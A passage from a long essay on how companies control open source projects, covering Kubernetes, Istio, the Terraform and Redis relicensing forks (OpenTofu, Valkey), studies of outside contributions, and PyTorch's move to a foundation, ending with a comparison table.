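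A competitor's design thus became the default in a product that Google sells. Google had little reason to resist, since its customers also wanted better security, and Red Hat no longer had to maintain a separate system that would drift away from everyone else's. Like SELinux in Android, the feature came from an organisation with paid engineers. Kubernetes went further than Android by letting Red Hat's engineers approve much of the later work themselves. Liggitt later moved to Google and won a seat on the Steering Committee.

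### The removal of built-in Docker support

Kubernetes originally started containers through Docker, the tool that had made containers popular. In December 2016 it added a standard interface that let other programs do that job. Docker's engine didn't support the interface, so the project kept an adapter, called dockershim, inside the Kubernetes software on every machine. Contributors had to maintain the adapter and work around it whenever they added a feature that Docker couldn't handle.

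In December 2020 the project announced that it would remove the adapter. Kubernetes would still run containers built with Docker, because other programs can run the same packages, but many users thought it wouldn't. A group of contributors that included Cosgrove quickly published an explanation telling people not to panic. Some administrators did have to switch their machines to another program, and some monitoring and security tools that connected directly to Docker stopped working.

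SIG Node, the group responsible for the software on each machine, made this decision by adopting a proposal from Davanum Srinivas, who worked at VMware. One of the group's two chairs worked at Google, but the other worked at Red Hat. Srinivas sat on the Steering Committee at the time, but the committee had no vote because the question was technical.

Users could comment on the proposal in public, but few people who only run Kubernetes follow a SIG's proposals, and most learned of the plan from the release notes. SIG Node surveyed users about their readiness in November 2021, nearly a year after the announcement. The objections may have helped delay the removal. The project had first given late 2021 as the earliest date for a release without the adapter, and it removed the adapter in version 1.24, in May 2022.

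The engineers who decided to drop the adapter had a good technical case, and they would otherwise have had to keep maintaining it. Their employers also had less to lose than many users. Red Hat had already replaced Docker in OpenShift, and Google already offered an alternative in its hosted service. Large vendors could make the switch once for thousands of customers, while a small company that ran Kubernetes itself had to do it on its own.

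People who wanted to keep Docker had an easier option than Brave had when Google dropped old-style extensions from Chrome. Docker and Mirantis, a company that had bought part of Docker's business, agreed to maintain the adapter as a separate program. Kubernetes' standard interface made this practical because the adapter no longer had to be updated every time Kubernetes changed internally.

### Ingress NGINX: many users and almost no maintainers

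Gryglicki estimates that companies paid employees to do at least 94% of the work on Kubernetes in 2017. This gives the most influence to firms that can afford full-time engineers, and it leaves gaps where many firms use something but none pays for its upkeep.

Ingress NGINX fell into that gap. It is an add-on, maintained within the Kubernetes project, that receives traffic from the internet and passes each request to the right program. In March 2025 the security company Wiz reported a set of serious flaws in it and estimated that they left 43% of cloud environments vulnerable. Yet for years only one or two people had developed it, in their evenings and at weekends. They had announced a plan to replace it and asked for help, but too few people came forward. In November 2025 Kubernetes gave users until March 2026 to move to something else, after which there would be no more fixes, even for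 security flaws (*Ingress NGINX Retirement*, 2025).

Some of the add-on's problems came from letting users insert their own pieces of configuration. This flexibility had made the add-on popular, but its maintainers had come to regard it as a security risk, and fixing the problem properly would have taken a team.

The Steering Committee could do little about Ingress NGINX's shortage of maintainers. Early in 2026 it joined the project's security team in warning users that all patches would end, as Last Week in Kubernetes Development reported, but it can't assign engineers, because they work for other organizations. The CNCF generally avoids hiring engineers so as not to compete with its member companies, according to its 2020 report, although it has paid contractors to write tests and spent $250,000 on a security audit. Any of the companies that relied on Ingress NGINX could have assigned someone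 to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the number of people maintaining critical projects of this kind as "dangerously thin".

Oracle's critics wanted a foundation for MySQL partly because Oracle had cut its staff. A foundation would let other companies take over the work, but Ingress NGINX suggests they don't always do so.

### Istio, where Google held on longer

Google handled Istio quite differently. Istio controls and encrypts traffic between the parts of an application, often one running on Kubernetes. Google and IBM launched it in 2017 with the ride-hailing company Lyft, and IBM expected it to follow Kubernetes into the CNCF.

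In July 2020 Google instead placed the Istio trademark in the Open Usage Commons, a new non-profit it had set up to hold the names of open source projects. Google presented it as a neutral way to manage trademarks. IBM publicly objected that Google had broken a commitment to give Istio to the CNCF. Companies that sold Istio products wanted the name to belong to a body that Google had not created.

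Istio changed how it distributed power that August. Its Steering Committee now has nine seats allocated to companies in proportion to their recent contributions, and four seats for which project members elect people from companies that hold none of the nine (Istio, 2026). The Steering Committee elects the Technical Oversight Committee, which leads the technical work. In August 2026, four candidates stood for three seats on the technical committee, and the three incumbents won (Box, 2026, *Istio Project Announces 2026 Technical Oversight Committee Election Results*).

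Under these rules, a company that assigns more engineers to Istio can get more seats, while Kubernetes limits every company to two, however much it contributes. Istio's system more accurately reflects who does the work, but it also makes it easier for the largest contributor to stay in charge.

Google and the Istio committee applied to join the CNCF in April 2022. The CNCF accepted the project that September and took over its trademark, two years after IBM had asked for this. IBM's objection probably helped, but Istio also stood to gain, since most of the other tools that companies used with Kubernetes were already in the CNCF. IBM had much more bargaining power than a volunteer with the same complaint would have had, because it had co-founded the project and employed many of its engineers.

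### The five kinds of influence

People outside Google now make most of the contributions to Kubernetes, and many of them can approve changes without asking Google. The first question, whether the company accepts outsiders' patches, therefore hardly applies any more.

Access control is the clearest example of a Kubernetes feature that began outside Google. It came from a company that competes with Google for the same customers, and it changed the security rules of every standard installation.

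There is weaker evidence that objections reverse decisions. SIG Node removed Docker support despite complaints, though later than it had first planned. Engineers from several companies made that decision, so it doesn't show that Google can ignore outsiders. It does suggest that users who don't contribute may have no more say under shared governance than under a single owner. Google came closer to a true reversal when it changed course over Istio's trademark, where IBM was the main objector.

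Kubernetes has the strongest binding vote of the projects examined so far. Contributors elect the whole steering committee, and Google can neither appoint its members nor overrule it. The vote covers only who writes the rules. SIG leads and approvers decide what the software does, and they usually get those roles through years of paid work.

No large group has forked Kubernetes and left. Red Hat, Google, Amazon and others sell their own versions, but they build on the same upstream code and pass the same conformance tests. These companies could maintain a fork more easily than almost anyone who objects to Android or Chromium, but they have less need for one because they can change the original.

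## Terraform and Redis: contributors who left and forked

Terraform and Redis, unlike Kubernetes, each belonged to one company, so the firms that built on them had no say over the licence. In August 2023 HashiCorp put new versions of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, under a licence that shuts out competitors. In March 2024 the company Redis made a similar change for its database, also called Redis. Both times, other companies continued developing the last open version without the owner.

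### How a company changes a licence

An owner can't take back an open source licence it has already granted, but it can publish the next version on different terms. HashiCorp's contributor agreement gave it the rights to outsiders' code, as Oracle's does for MySQL. Terraform was under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), which requires anyone who distributes a changed file to keep that file under the MPL, so without the agreement HashiCorp could not have put volunteers' changes under stricter terms.

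HashiCorp used to tell contributors, in the introduction to its contributor agreement, that the agreement would help keep its projects under free and open source licences. Edge (2023) reports in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* that the company changed this wording to "source code-available licenses". Nobody could relicense Linux this way, because its contributors sign no such agreement and tens of thousands of them hold the copyright to their own parts.

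Redis's permissive BSD licence let anyone use the code in a product with stricter terms if they kept the copyright notice. In 2018 the company promised that Redis would always stay under the BSD licence, but it broke that promise six years later.

Neither change affected versions that were already out. Terraform 1.5.7 stays under the MPL permanently, as the blogger Vivian Voss notes, and each later version switches to the MPL about four years after its release, starting with 1.6.0 in October 2027. Anyone can still copy, change and sell version 1.5.7, but they lose access to HashiCorp's later work, including security fixes, until those four years are up.

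### The Terraform manifesto

Terraform creates the servers, networks and databases that engineers describe in text files. HashiCorp sold paid editions of it, and smaller companies, including Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, sold competing services.

MariaDB, the company behind the MySQL fork, created the new licence. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* lets people use Terraform in their own business but not in a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's. In its announcement, HashiCorp complained of vendors who profited from open source "without providing material contributions back" (HashiCorp).

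Dawn Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) partly supports this complaint. In the year before the change, 21 HashiCorp employees made at least five commits each to Terraform's main repository, and together they made 82% of all commits. Only two outsiders made five or more, for a total of 13. These figures leave out the plugins and reusable configurations that outsiders wrote elsewhere, which were part of why people chose Terraform.

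Competitors and users published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return Terraform to an open licence and keep it there. They argued that the word "competitive" was so vague that lawful use could become unlawful whenever HashiCorp launched a new product or reinterpreted the word. By 25 August, more than 100 companies and 400 individuals had pledged support. HashiCorp had not replied, so the organisers announced a fork that day, as OpenTofu reported. Their engineers had started on it a week earlier, reasoning that they would lose only a week's work if HashiCorp gave way.

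HashiCorp's chief executive, Dave McJannet, came closest to an explicit refusal that October. In The Stack's *HashiCorp CEO predicts OSS-free Silicon Valley unless the open source model evolves*, he argued that foundations let big companies protect themselves from innovation, and that no open source companies would be left in Silicon Valley if foundations kept adopting forks like this one. HashiCorp was not willing to discuss the licence with the four main companies affected, but McJannet said it had offered to keep working with them if they paid some of its research and development costs, and that they had declined.

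The fork, by then called OpenTofu, joined the Linux Foundation on 20 September. The Linux Foundation (2023) announced pledges from more than 140 organisations, including at least 18 full-time developers for five years.

### Features that Terraform users had requested

Terraform keeps a record of everything it has created in a "state file", which often contains passwords in plain text. Sebastian Stadil, who founded Scalr and helped start OpenTofu, said in The Stack's *The Big Interview* that HashiCorp had rejected patches to encrypt this file in 2014 and 2015, and blamed a conflict with the company's paid product. Stadil competes with HashiCorp, so his account of its motives may be biased.

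OpenTofu released state encryption in version 1.7 on 30 April 2024, about eight months after the fork. Two people from outside the core team helped write it, one of them from the mortgage company Interhyp. Users have to turn it on. *Secrets in Terraform State* (Fee, 2026) describes HashiCorp's different approach to the same problem. In November 2024 and February 2025, HashiCorp added ways to use a password without writing it to the state file. Competition from the fork may have sped up HashiCorp's work, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

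Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting stops Terraform from deleting something important, such as a database. Since 2016, users had asked to control the setting with a variable, so that one shared configuration could protect the production database and leave test databases easy to delete. HashiCorp never added this, but OpenTofu did in May 2026, according to InfoQ's *OpenTofu 1.12* (2026). OpenTofu's July 2024 release had already let people use variables in parts of the configuration where Terraform had not allowed them, which users had requested in more than 30 separate issues.

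So the fork shipped features that outsiders had failed to get from HashiCorp. Its developers also publish a list of the most upvoted requests and encourage people to vote, although the votes aren't binding.

### Valkey, eight days later

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory instead of on disk, which makes it very fast. Websites use it for information they need constantly, such as who is logged in. Cloud providers sold it as a hosted service. On 20 March 2024, the company behind it, also called Redis, said it could not sustain its business while they profited from its open source work. The company moved new versions to two licences that restrict such services. One of them, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), requires a provider to publish nearly all the software it uses to run the service.

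Outsiders were far more important to Redis than to Terraform. Twelve people from other companies, including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, had made 54% of the commits in the previous year. Two of the five members of the core team that ran the project worked for Amazon and Alibaba. They had a say in technical decisions but not in the licence.

On 28 March they and other contributors started Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4, at the Linux Foundation. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap publicly backed it. Two years later, Oracle declined to join a foundation for MySQL, its own database.

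The companies supported Valkey mainly by paying their own engineers to work on it. In the first six months, Foster found 29 people at ten companies with at least five commits, and 18 of them had worked on Redis before. Amazon employed 13 of the 29. Google's staff added 41% of the new lines, but most of these came from two formatting patches. Over the whole first year, 52 people at 13 companies made at least five commits, and 22 of them were former Redis contributors (Foster 2026, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*).

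### Who wrote the code before and after

Foster also studied Elasticsearch, a search engine whose owner, Elastic, dropped its open source licence in February 2021. The table shows the share of commits made by regular contributors, meaning people who made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch, or five for the other projects.

| Project | Owner's staff, year before | Outsiders, year before | Owner's staff, after | Outsiders, after |
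|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 92% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| Terraform | 82% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| Redis | 28% | 54% | 74% | 0% |

The "after" columns cover a year for Elasticsearch and Terraform and six months for Redis. Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no outside code because they had hardly any to begin with. Redis lost every regular outside contributor. Foster identified employers partly by hand, but the difference is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

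*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) found a similar pattern in four relicensed projects: Terraform, MongoDB, Kibana and Schema Registry. The owners' staff made most commits before and after the license change, activity held steady or fell slightly, and the main outside contributors did not leave en masse. Redis, which wasn't in the sample, had a very different result because outsiders had been doing so much of the work.

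In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people at 11 organisations made at least five commits to it, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before. Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, which had competed with HashiCorp, wrote about 80% of the new lines, and Spacelift alone wrote 55%. Most of the 140 organisations that had pledged support never had a regular contributor in the main repository. In September 2024, just after Foster's year of data ended, Spacelift hired Martin Atkins, who had worked on Terraform at HashiCorp for years (Spacelift, *Two million and three things to celebrate in the OpenTofu community*, 2024).

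Amazon forked Elasticsearch in April 2021 and called its version OpenSearch. Only nine people had worked on both projects, and five of them were Amazon employees. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the lines added in the first year and still wrote 63% in the year before September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation.

### Why Redis returned to open source

On 1 May 2025 Redis added an open source licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), as a third option alongside the two it had adopted in 2024. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, wrote that the 2024 change had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had rejoined the company in late 2024, wrote that colleagues were already discussing the AGPL when he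 arrived and that developers had never accepted the SSPL as an open licence.

Neither statement gives the fork as the reason for the return. Trollope even counted the fork as a success, because the cloud providers were now paying for their own development. But both men were concerned about lost goodwill, and Valkey had made that loss much more serious by giving the contributors another project to join. The fork was probably part of the reason for Redis's decision.

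Redis also gave up little by returning to an open source licence. Under the AGPL, a provider that changes the program and offers it over a network must publish its changes, so the licence still discourages the companies Redis had been trying to stop. The reversal was only partial, because Valkey's developers can't copy AGPL code into their program and keep it under the BSD licence, though Redis can copy their code.

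Elastic faced a fork and added the AGPL in August 2024, three and a half years after it had dropped its open licence. HashiCorp also faced a fork but has kept its restrictive licence. MongoDB, which started this wave of changes in 2018, never faced a lasting fork and did not return to an open licence. Four companies, including Redis, are too few to separate the effect of a fork from other influences. Money may also have mattered, since Foster cites an analysis by the firm RedMonk that found no evidence that dropping an open licence improves a company's finances.

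### Both forks in 2026

OpenTofu joined the CNCF, the home of Kubernetes, on 23 April 2025 after a majority of its community voted for the move (Masiero, *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*). It joined at the "sandbox" stage, the foundation's entry level, so the CNCF has not yet judged it mature. In March, the CNCF (2026) described the project's focus as moving from early adoption to production use and long-term survival. Version 1.13 came out in September with official builds for Windows computers with ARM processors and an early tool for checking configurations (Linuxiac, *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning*, 2026).

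Valkey's developers released version 9.0 in October 2025, and Amazon sells the fork as a hosted service for less than it charges for Redis. In March 2026 Foster reported that people were using both the originals and the forks, and that the originals had lost some users, especially where the fork had started in a foundation. She measured use by how many people bookmarked or copied each project on GitHub, which is a rough sign of interest and doesn't show how many companies switched.

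### What a viable fork needs

For a fork like these, the last open version has to allow commercial use. Terraform, Redis and Elasticsearch had three different licences, and all of them did. The licence doesn't have to be permissive, since MariaDB grew from MySQL's GPL code. But forks of relicensed projects have a harder task than MariaDB, because MariaDB's developers can still copy the MySQL code Oracle publishes, while OpenTofu's developers have to write their own version of anything HashiCorp adds.

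Money matters more to a fork's survival than experience with the code. Valkey had engineers who knew the code, as most successful forks of the past did when they began, but OpenTofu and OpenSearch survived with few or none. All three had companies whose own products depended on the fork. Whether a fork gets that support depends heavily on the companies' plans. Amazon had as much reason as anyone to fork MongoDB, but it instead built DocumentDB, its own service that works with programs written for MongoDB.

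A fork also needs a new name and a new way to reach users. Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, compared seven forks by who kept the name, the web address and the channel for updates. The developers of OpenTofu had to rename the program throughout its code and run their own registry, the service users download plugins from. By April 2024 the registry was handling more than a million requests a day.

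Users have to be able to switch easily. Valkey worked with programs written for Redis and could read Redis's data files, and OpenTofu kept Terraform's file format, as Voss explains. So a company could switch without rewriting its software or waiting for others to switch. Thorium's developers didn't have this advantage when they kept JPEG XL support.

Each of these forks now belongs to a foundation, but one company can still steer a foundation's project if it employs all the engineers. Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs, belongs to the CNCF, but all its maintainers worked for Buoyant. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) recounts how Buoyant stopped giving away ready-to-run stable versions in February 2024 and kept them for its customers. Buoyant says the change made it profitable and paid for more maintainers. OpenTofu has spread its work among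 more employers, but it would be in trouble if Spacelift left.

### The five kinds of influence

Redis had accepted more commits from outsiders than from its own staff, and some outsiders helped run the project, but outsiders had no vote on the licence. HashiCorp accepted few outside patches to Terraform itself and gave outsiders no vote either.

Outsiders got the features they had wanted in Terraform by building them in OpenTofu. The clearest case of a company changing its mind is Redis's partial return to an open licence, which took 13 months.

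All three forks pass the test for viability, and they gave outsiders more control than patches or petitions had. Valkey's contributors now jointly run a database they had helped write when someone else controlled it. But they lost the Redis name and have no more say than before over what the company Redis does with it.

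## What studies of many projects find, and PyTorch's move to a foundation

The disputes over Terraform's licence and Chrome's image formats became famous partly because they were unusual, so studies that compare many projects give a better idea of what outsiders normally get from a company-controlled project. The most useful distinction in this research is between outsiders seeing a project's work and changing it.

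### Watching and having a say

*The Role of Participation Architecture in Growing Sponsored Open Source Communities* (West and O'Mahony, 2008) compared 12 open source projects started by companies with five started by individuals. It distinguished two kinds of openness. A project is transparent if outsiders can read the code, follow the discussions and see the plans for the next release. It is accessible if some outsiders can also change the code directly or take part in planning. *Managing sponsored open source communities* (West, 2008) described the two as "letting others watch" and "letting others have a say".

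According to extracts in the P2P Foundation's *Openness in Open Source Software Development*, ten of the 12 company projects let anyone read the latest working code, but only five explained publicly how an outsider could earn commit rights. All five projects started by individuals explained this. Six of the seven companies that didn't still encouraged people to email them patches. The community decided when to release a new version in two of the company projects and in four of the five started by individuals, with Linux the exception.

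The companies that withheld commit rights told the researchers that granting them would bring in more contributors, but they did not want to lose that much control over their code. One company set up a foundation whose members could vote, and participation then grew faster than it ever had. The votes may not have caused that growth, because this is a single project and a company that expects many contributors has more reason to share control.

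Some companies hardly needed outside contributors. In the P2P Foundation's *Autonomous vs Sponsored Open Source Community*, West and O'Mahony explain that the most closed projects brought their owners publicity, cheap distribution and lower marketing costs, while the owners paid for development themselves. MySQL was one of the projects that relied on its owner's resources. Galoppini discussed the study in *Open Source Communities* in July 2008, and Giuseppe Maxia, who led MySQL's community team at Sun, replied that MySQL had far more users than any other open source database but "a very limited number of external contributors". Until a year earlier, its developers had talked to each other only on an internal chat system. MySQL was therefore largely closed to outside developers before Oracle bought it, and Oracle inherited the arrangement its critics later complained about.

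### A score for openness

In 2011 the research firm VisionMobile tried to measure this kind of openness with its Open Governance Index, which gave each project one to four points on each of 13 questions. Five questions covered access, such as whether everyone got the source code at the same time and whether the roadmap was public. Another five covered development, including whether any developer could become a committer. Two covered whether the owner used its trademark or its control of app distribution to restrict what others built, and one covered whether some members had more rights than others.

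| Project | What it was | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | Programming tools | 84% |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 71% |
| WebKit | Browser engine | 68% |
| Mozilla | Firefox browser | 65% |
| MeeGo | Operating system for phones and other devices | 61% |
| Qt | Toolkit for building applications | 58% |
| Symbian | Phone operating system | 58% |
| Android | Phone operating system | 23% |

Android came last by 35 points in SlashData's *A new way of measuring Openness, from Android to WebKit* (2011), published when the firm was called VisionMobile. According to the report, Android lost points because some developers got the code before others, Google published no roadmap, and outsiders could not become committers. *Android scores last in open source analysis* (Brown, 2011) quotes the report's finding that Google shared its private code with two arbitrarily chosen manufacturers six to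 nine months before everyone else. Google's later restrictions, including its move to two source releases a year, are consistent with the low score.

Android's last-place ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. VisionMobile gave permissive licences more points than copyleft ones because mobile companies were more comfortable with permissive licences. Ryan Paul of the technology site Ars Technica objected that a permissive licence makes code easier to reuse but does not necessarily make a project's governance more open. If anything, scoring licences this way raised Android's score and lowered Linux's. VisionMobile also admitted that its published method wrongly listed a bonus for projects that required contributors to hand over their copyright.

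Eclipse ranked first, but Mike Milinkovich, who ran the Eclipse Foundation, also had doubts. He wrote in the foundation's *A Little Open Recognition* (2011) that he was surprised to finish ahead of Linux and Mozilla, and that with any such analysis "the methodology determines the outcome". He thought the approach was generally consistent and fair, but pointed out in the comments that it gave projects points for reporting which companies their contributors worked for. The Apache Software Foundation, which VisionMobile had not included, deliberately treats contributors as individuals and would have lost points for that. The EU-funded project webinos, which paid for part of the research, later cited the report as evidence that its own open governance was a strength.

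VisionMobile also concluded that the most open platforms would be the most successful in the long run. By January 2012 Nokia had closed Symbian, and neither Nokia nor Intel was still actively supporting MeeGo, while Android went on to run most of the world's phones. VisionMobile had already called Android's success a paradox and attributed it to Google's money and the billions that phone makers and networks spent to compete with the iPhone. As Android shows, an owner with enough money can build a popular platform without giving outsiders a say.

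The index scores rules rather than actual influence, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in influence. Oracle's 2026 governance model for MySQL would probably score higher than no model because it explains how to become a committer, even though it leaves Oracle in control. Many projects have no such document to score. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects, 1,000 for each of eight licences, and found that 54 had a non-empty governance file. The search covered only files with "governance" in the name, so it missed projects that keep their rules elsewhere, but the number would still be small if it were several times higher.

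### How companies treat outsiders' patches

Counting what happens to patches avoids relying on written rules that projects may not follow. *Who drives company-owned OSS projects* (Dias, Steinmacher and Pinto, 2018) examined about 12,000 pull requests to five projects that GitHub had started and still maintained, from each project's beginning to January 2018.

| Project | What it does | Outside contributors | Pull requests from outsiders | Pull requests from employees | Outsiders' share |
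|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | Text editor | 365 | 1,546 | 2,206 | 41% |
| Electron | Builds desktop apps from web code | 681 | 2,442 | 1,385 | 64% |
| Git LFS | Stores large files | 82 | 435 | 938 | 32% |
| Hubot | Chat robot | 241 | 557 | 131 | 81% |
| Linguist | Detects programming languages | 645 | 1,860 | 579 | 76% |

Outsiders sent about 57% of all pull requests, but they outnumbered employees 18 to 1, and 76% of outsiders sent only one pull request. The average employee sent 47. Even in Electron, where most pull requests came from outside, two employees processed 85% of them.

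Outsiders also waited longer. GitHub took 11.37 days on average to process an outsider's pull request and 2.61 days to process an employee's. A few very old requests inflate both averages. For example, one outsider's 32-line improvement to Hubot's documentation waited about three years, apparently because the maintainers had forgotten it. Reviewers dealt with three quarters of the outsiders' requests within five days and three quarters of the employees' within one. If an outsider's request and an employee's are picked at random, the chance that the outsider's took longer is about 24 percentage points higher than the chance that it was faster, which Dias and colleagues classed as a small difference.

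In four of the five projects, outsiders sent most of the pull requests that GitHub rejected. Those counts alone don't show discrimination, because outsiders sent most of the requests in three of the projects and would have had most of the rejections there even if reviewers had treated everyone alike. Atom's employees also described what the project needed in a public issue before they wrote the code, so their colleagues were expecting it. Dias and colleagues suggest that outsiders often wrote patches to meet needs of their own that did not fit the direction GitHub had set. If so, outsiders would have had little effect on the roadmap even if reviewers were fair.

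The study found that outsiders sometimes did the merging. In Linguist, people classed as outsiders processed 78% of pull requests, though some of them may have been GitHub staff or former staff. The researchers identified employees by a marker on their GitHub accounts, then checked the ten most active contributors to each project by hand. Of these 48 people, 12 had worked for GitHub but lacked the marker. The researchers reclassified those 12, but probably missed others among the people they did not check.

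Most outsiders did not try to steer these projects. In a sample of accepted pull requests to Atom, outsiders most often fixed the documentation, for example by repairing a broken link, though a few made complex changes to the code. *Refactoring from 9 to 5?* (Dias, Barbosa and colleagues, 2020) returned to five GitHub projects and found that most of the volunteers' contributions were re-engineering, or reworking existing code. GitHub's *How companies invest in open source* reports a similar division across the whole site, where people outside a company mostly contribute comments, questions, bug reports and reviews, and the company's developers write code at a much higher rate.

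Features are different because adding one can change the roadmap. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024), a study of the Rust programming language, which many companies help develop, found that occasional contributors whom companies paid worked on features more than volunteers did. This fits the history of SELinux in Android and access control in Kubernetes. The paper suggests that a company with its own objectives should hire volunteers who already work on the project, since they are more likely to balance those objectives against what other contributors want.

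Outsiders had sent two fifths of Atom's pull requests by 2018, but they had no vote when GitHub shut the project down in December 2022. They could copy the code and keep developing it without GitHub, and some did.

### Fewer projects that take patches

Even the weak influence that patches provide may be shrinking. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes projects whose maintainers write code with AI agents and no longer accept it from strangers. A maintainer who understands a problem can now have an agent write the fix in less time than it takes to check someone else's. In February 2026, GitHub responded to the rise in AI-assisted pull requests by letting projects turn off pull requests or limit them to approved people.

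One example is Codex, OpenAI's open source coding agent. OpenAI used to accept outside code but now takes it by invitation only, and asks everyone else for bug reports, analysis and background. Ladybird, a new browser, stopped accepting public pull requests, and its developers use agents heavily themselves. Ghostty, a terminal program, still accepts pull requests from newcomers, but only after a maintainer vouches for the person.

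Under these rules, users can still ask for a feature but can no longer improve its chances of being added by writing the code. Robles and German also expect fewer outsiders to become maintainers, because people traditionally earned that position by sending patches and learning from the reviews. The evidence for a trend is still thin, because they chose these examples from a collection of 209 projects with policies on AI contributions to illustrate the pattern, not to measure how common it is.

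### Companies that dominate, and companies that leave

Most projects with heavy company involvement have no single owner. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 92 papers, most of them case studies based on a project's public records. It describes the risks that a company will dominate a project's development to get the most out of it, or leave when its business strategy changes. Projects can be heavily exposed to these risks. Companies write more than 90% of the code in each release of OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services.

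*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) also reviews research finding that volunteers hesitate to work for free on a project that one company controls. A foundation can reassure them but, as with Linkerd, it doesn't spread the work by itself. In OpenStack, which also belongs to a foundation, about 10% of the companies involved make 80% of the commits.

### PyTorch before and after the handover

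PyTorch provides the best evidence on what a foundation changes, because two economists studied who contributed before and after Meta moved it to one. Most AI researchers use PyTorch to build and train models. A programmer describes a model in ordinary code, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust the model's weights and runs the work on specialised chips. Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch in 2017, and Meta's employees led its development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders that PyTorch's wide use had "been very valuable for us" because Meta could easily use the research that other people built with it.

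In September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia joined Meta on the founding board. The board manages the budget, the name and events, while a separate group of maintainers makes the technical decisions. Contributors do not elect the maintainers, many of whom worked for Meta at the time of the move. Meta therefore gave up ownership, but its engineers kept their technical authority, as Google's did at first with Kubernetes.

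In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) used PyTorch's 2022 move to a foundation to study how a company's control affects other companies' willingness to contribute. They distinguish access rights, which let others use a technology, from control rights, which let someone decide how it develops. PyTorch was already open source, so its users had access rights throughout, and the move mainly changed control.

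Total activity did not rise, according to Osborne's summary of an earlier version of the study. Instead, different companies did the work:

- Meta contributed significantly less.
- Chip makers contributed more.
- Companies that use PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed about as much as before.

The difference between chip makers and users arises because chip makers have more at stake. A chip maker has to put a lot of engineering time into making PyTorch run well on its chips, and that work is worth little anywhere else. If one company controls PyTorch, it could wait until that work is done and then favour another supplier or refuse the chip maker's later patches. Economists call this a "hold-up" problem. A foundation makes it less likely, so a chip maker can invest with more confidence. An app developer has put less work into PyTorch itself, so it has less to fear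 from PyTorch's owner.

This explanation is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to test. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, two months after the move, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, setting off a rush for AI chips. The cuts could have reduced Meta's contributions, and the rush could have increased the chip makers', no matter who owned PyTorch. Comparing PyTorch with other AI software can help rule out industry-wide changes, but it cannot separate the effect of the foundation from that of a change inside Meta at about the same time.

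The results are also about contributions, and a chip maker that contributes more code to support its own chips has not necessarily gained a say in the rest of PyTorch. But it probably has more influence than before, because its engineers become the people who understand that part of the code. Red Hat gained authority over access control in Kubernetes in much the same way.

### Why companies give AI software away

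Osborne studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation to learn why companies hand over AI projects. He drew on the companies' technical pitches before the donations, their blog posts afterwards, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies wanted outside contributors, lower development costs and more influence over industry standards, and they saw shared governance as the way to get them. The idea to donate often came from individual developers, who then had to persuade their employers.

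These are reasons to share control, but also to stay involved. A company that wants its design to become an industry standard has little to gain by handing over the project and then no longer working on it. According to one remark in the interviews, the main inventors still drive the projects after the donation. This is to be expected in the early years, when the inventors know the code best and their employer still pays them to work on it, as Google did with Kubernetes.

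Osborne also warns that companies use "democratising AI" to mean different things. It can mean making AI easier to use, helping more people develop it, sharing the profits, or sharing the decisions. It usually refers to use or development. A donation to a foundation is unusual because it also changes who makes the decisions, at least formally.

### The software cases side by side

The table shows who held each point of control in the six projects from the earlier sections, and what outsiders achieved. The Terraform and Redis columns describe the projects before their owners changed the licence, except for the reversals and forks, which came afterwards. The table omits PyTorch because the studies of it count contributions and do not follow individual decisions.

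| | Android | MySQL | Chromium | Kubernetes | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributor agreement** | With Google | With Oracle | With Google | With the CNCF | With HashiCorp | Not needed under its licence |
| **Roadmap** | Google | Oracle | Mostly Google | Groups of contributors | HashiCorp | Core team that included outsiders |
| **Commit rights** | Google staff | Oracle staff, for the core | Google staff and some outsiders | People from any employer | HashiCorp staff | Core team that included outsiders |
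| **Who pays for most of the work** | Google | Oracle | Google | Many companies | HashiCorp | Mostly other companies |
| **Name** | Google | Oracle | Google | Linux Foundation | HashiCorp | The company Redis |
| **Patches accepted** | Some | 43 in one release | Thousands a year | Most of the project | Few | Over half of commits |
| **Feature begun by outsiders** | SELinux | InnoDB | CSS Grid | Access control | State encryption, only in the fork | Outsiders had a say through the core team |
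| **Decision reversed** | Verification rule softened | Design documents published again | JPEG XL restored | Docker removal later than first planned | None | Open licence partly restored |
| **Binding vote** | None | None that clearly binds Oracle | A minority of votes, on web features | Whole Steering Committee | None | None on the licence |
| **Viable fork** | GrapheneOS, dependent on Google's code | MariaDB | Brave, dependent on Google's code | None, and little need for one | OpenTofu | Valkey |

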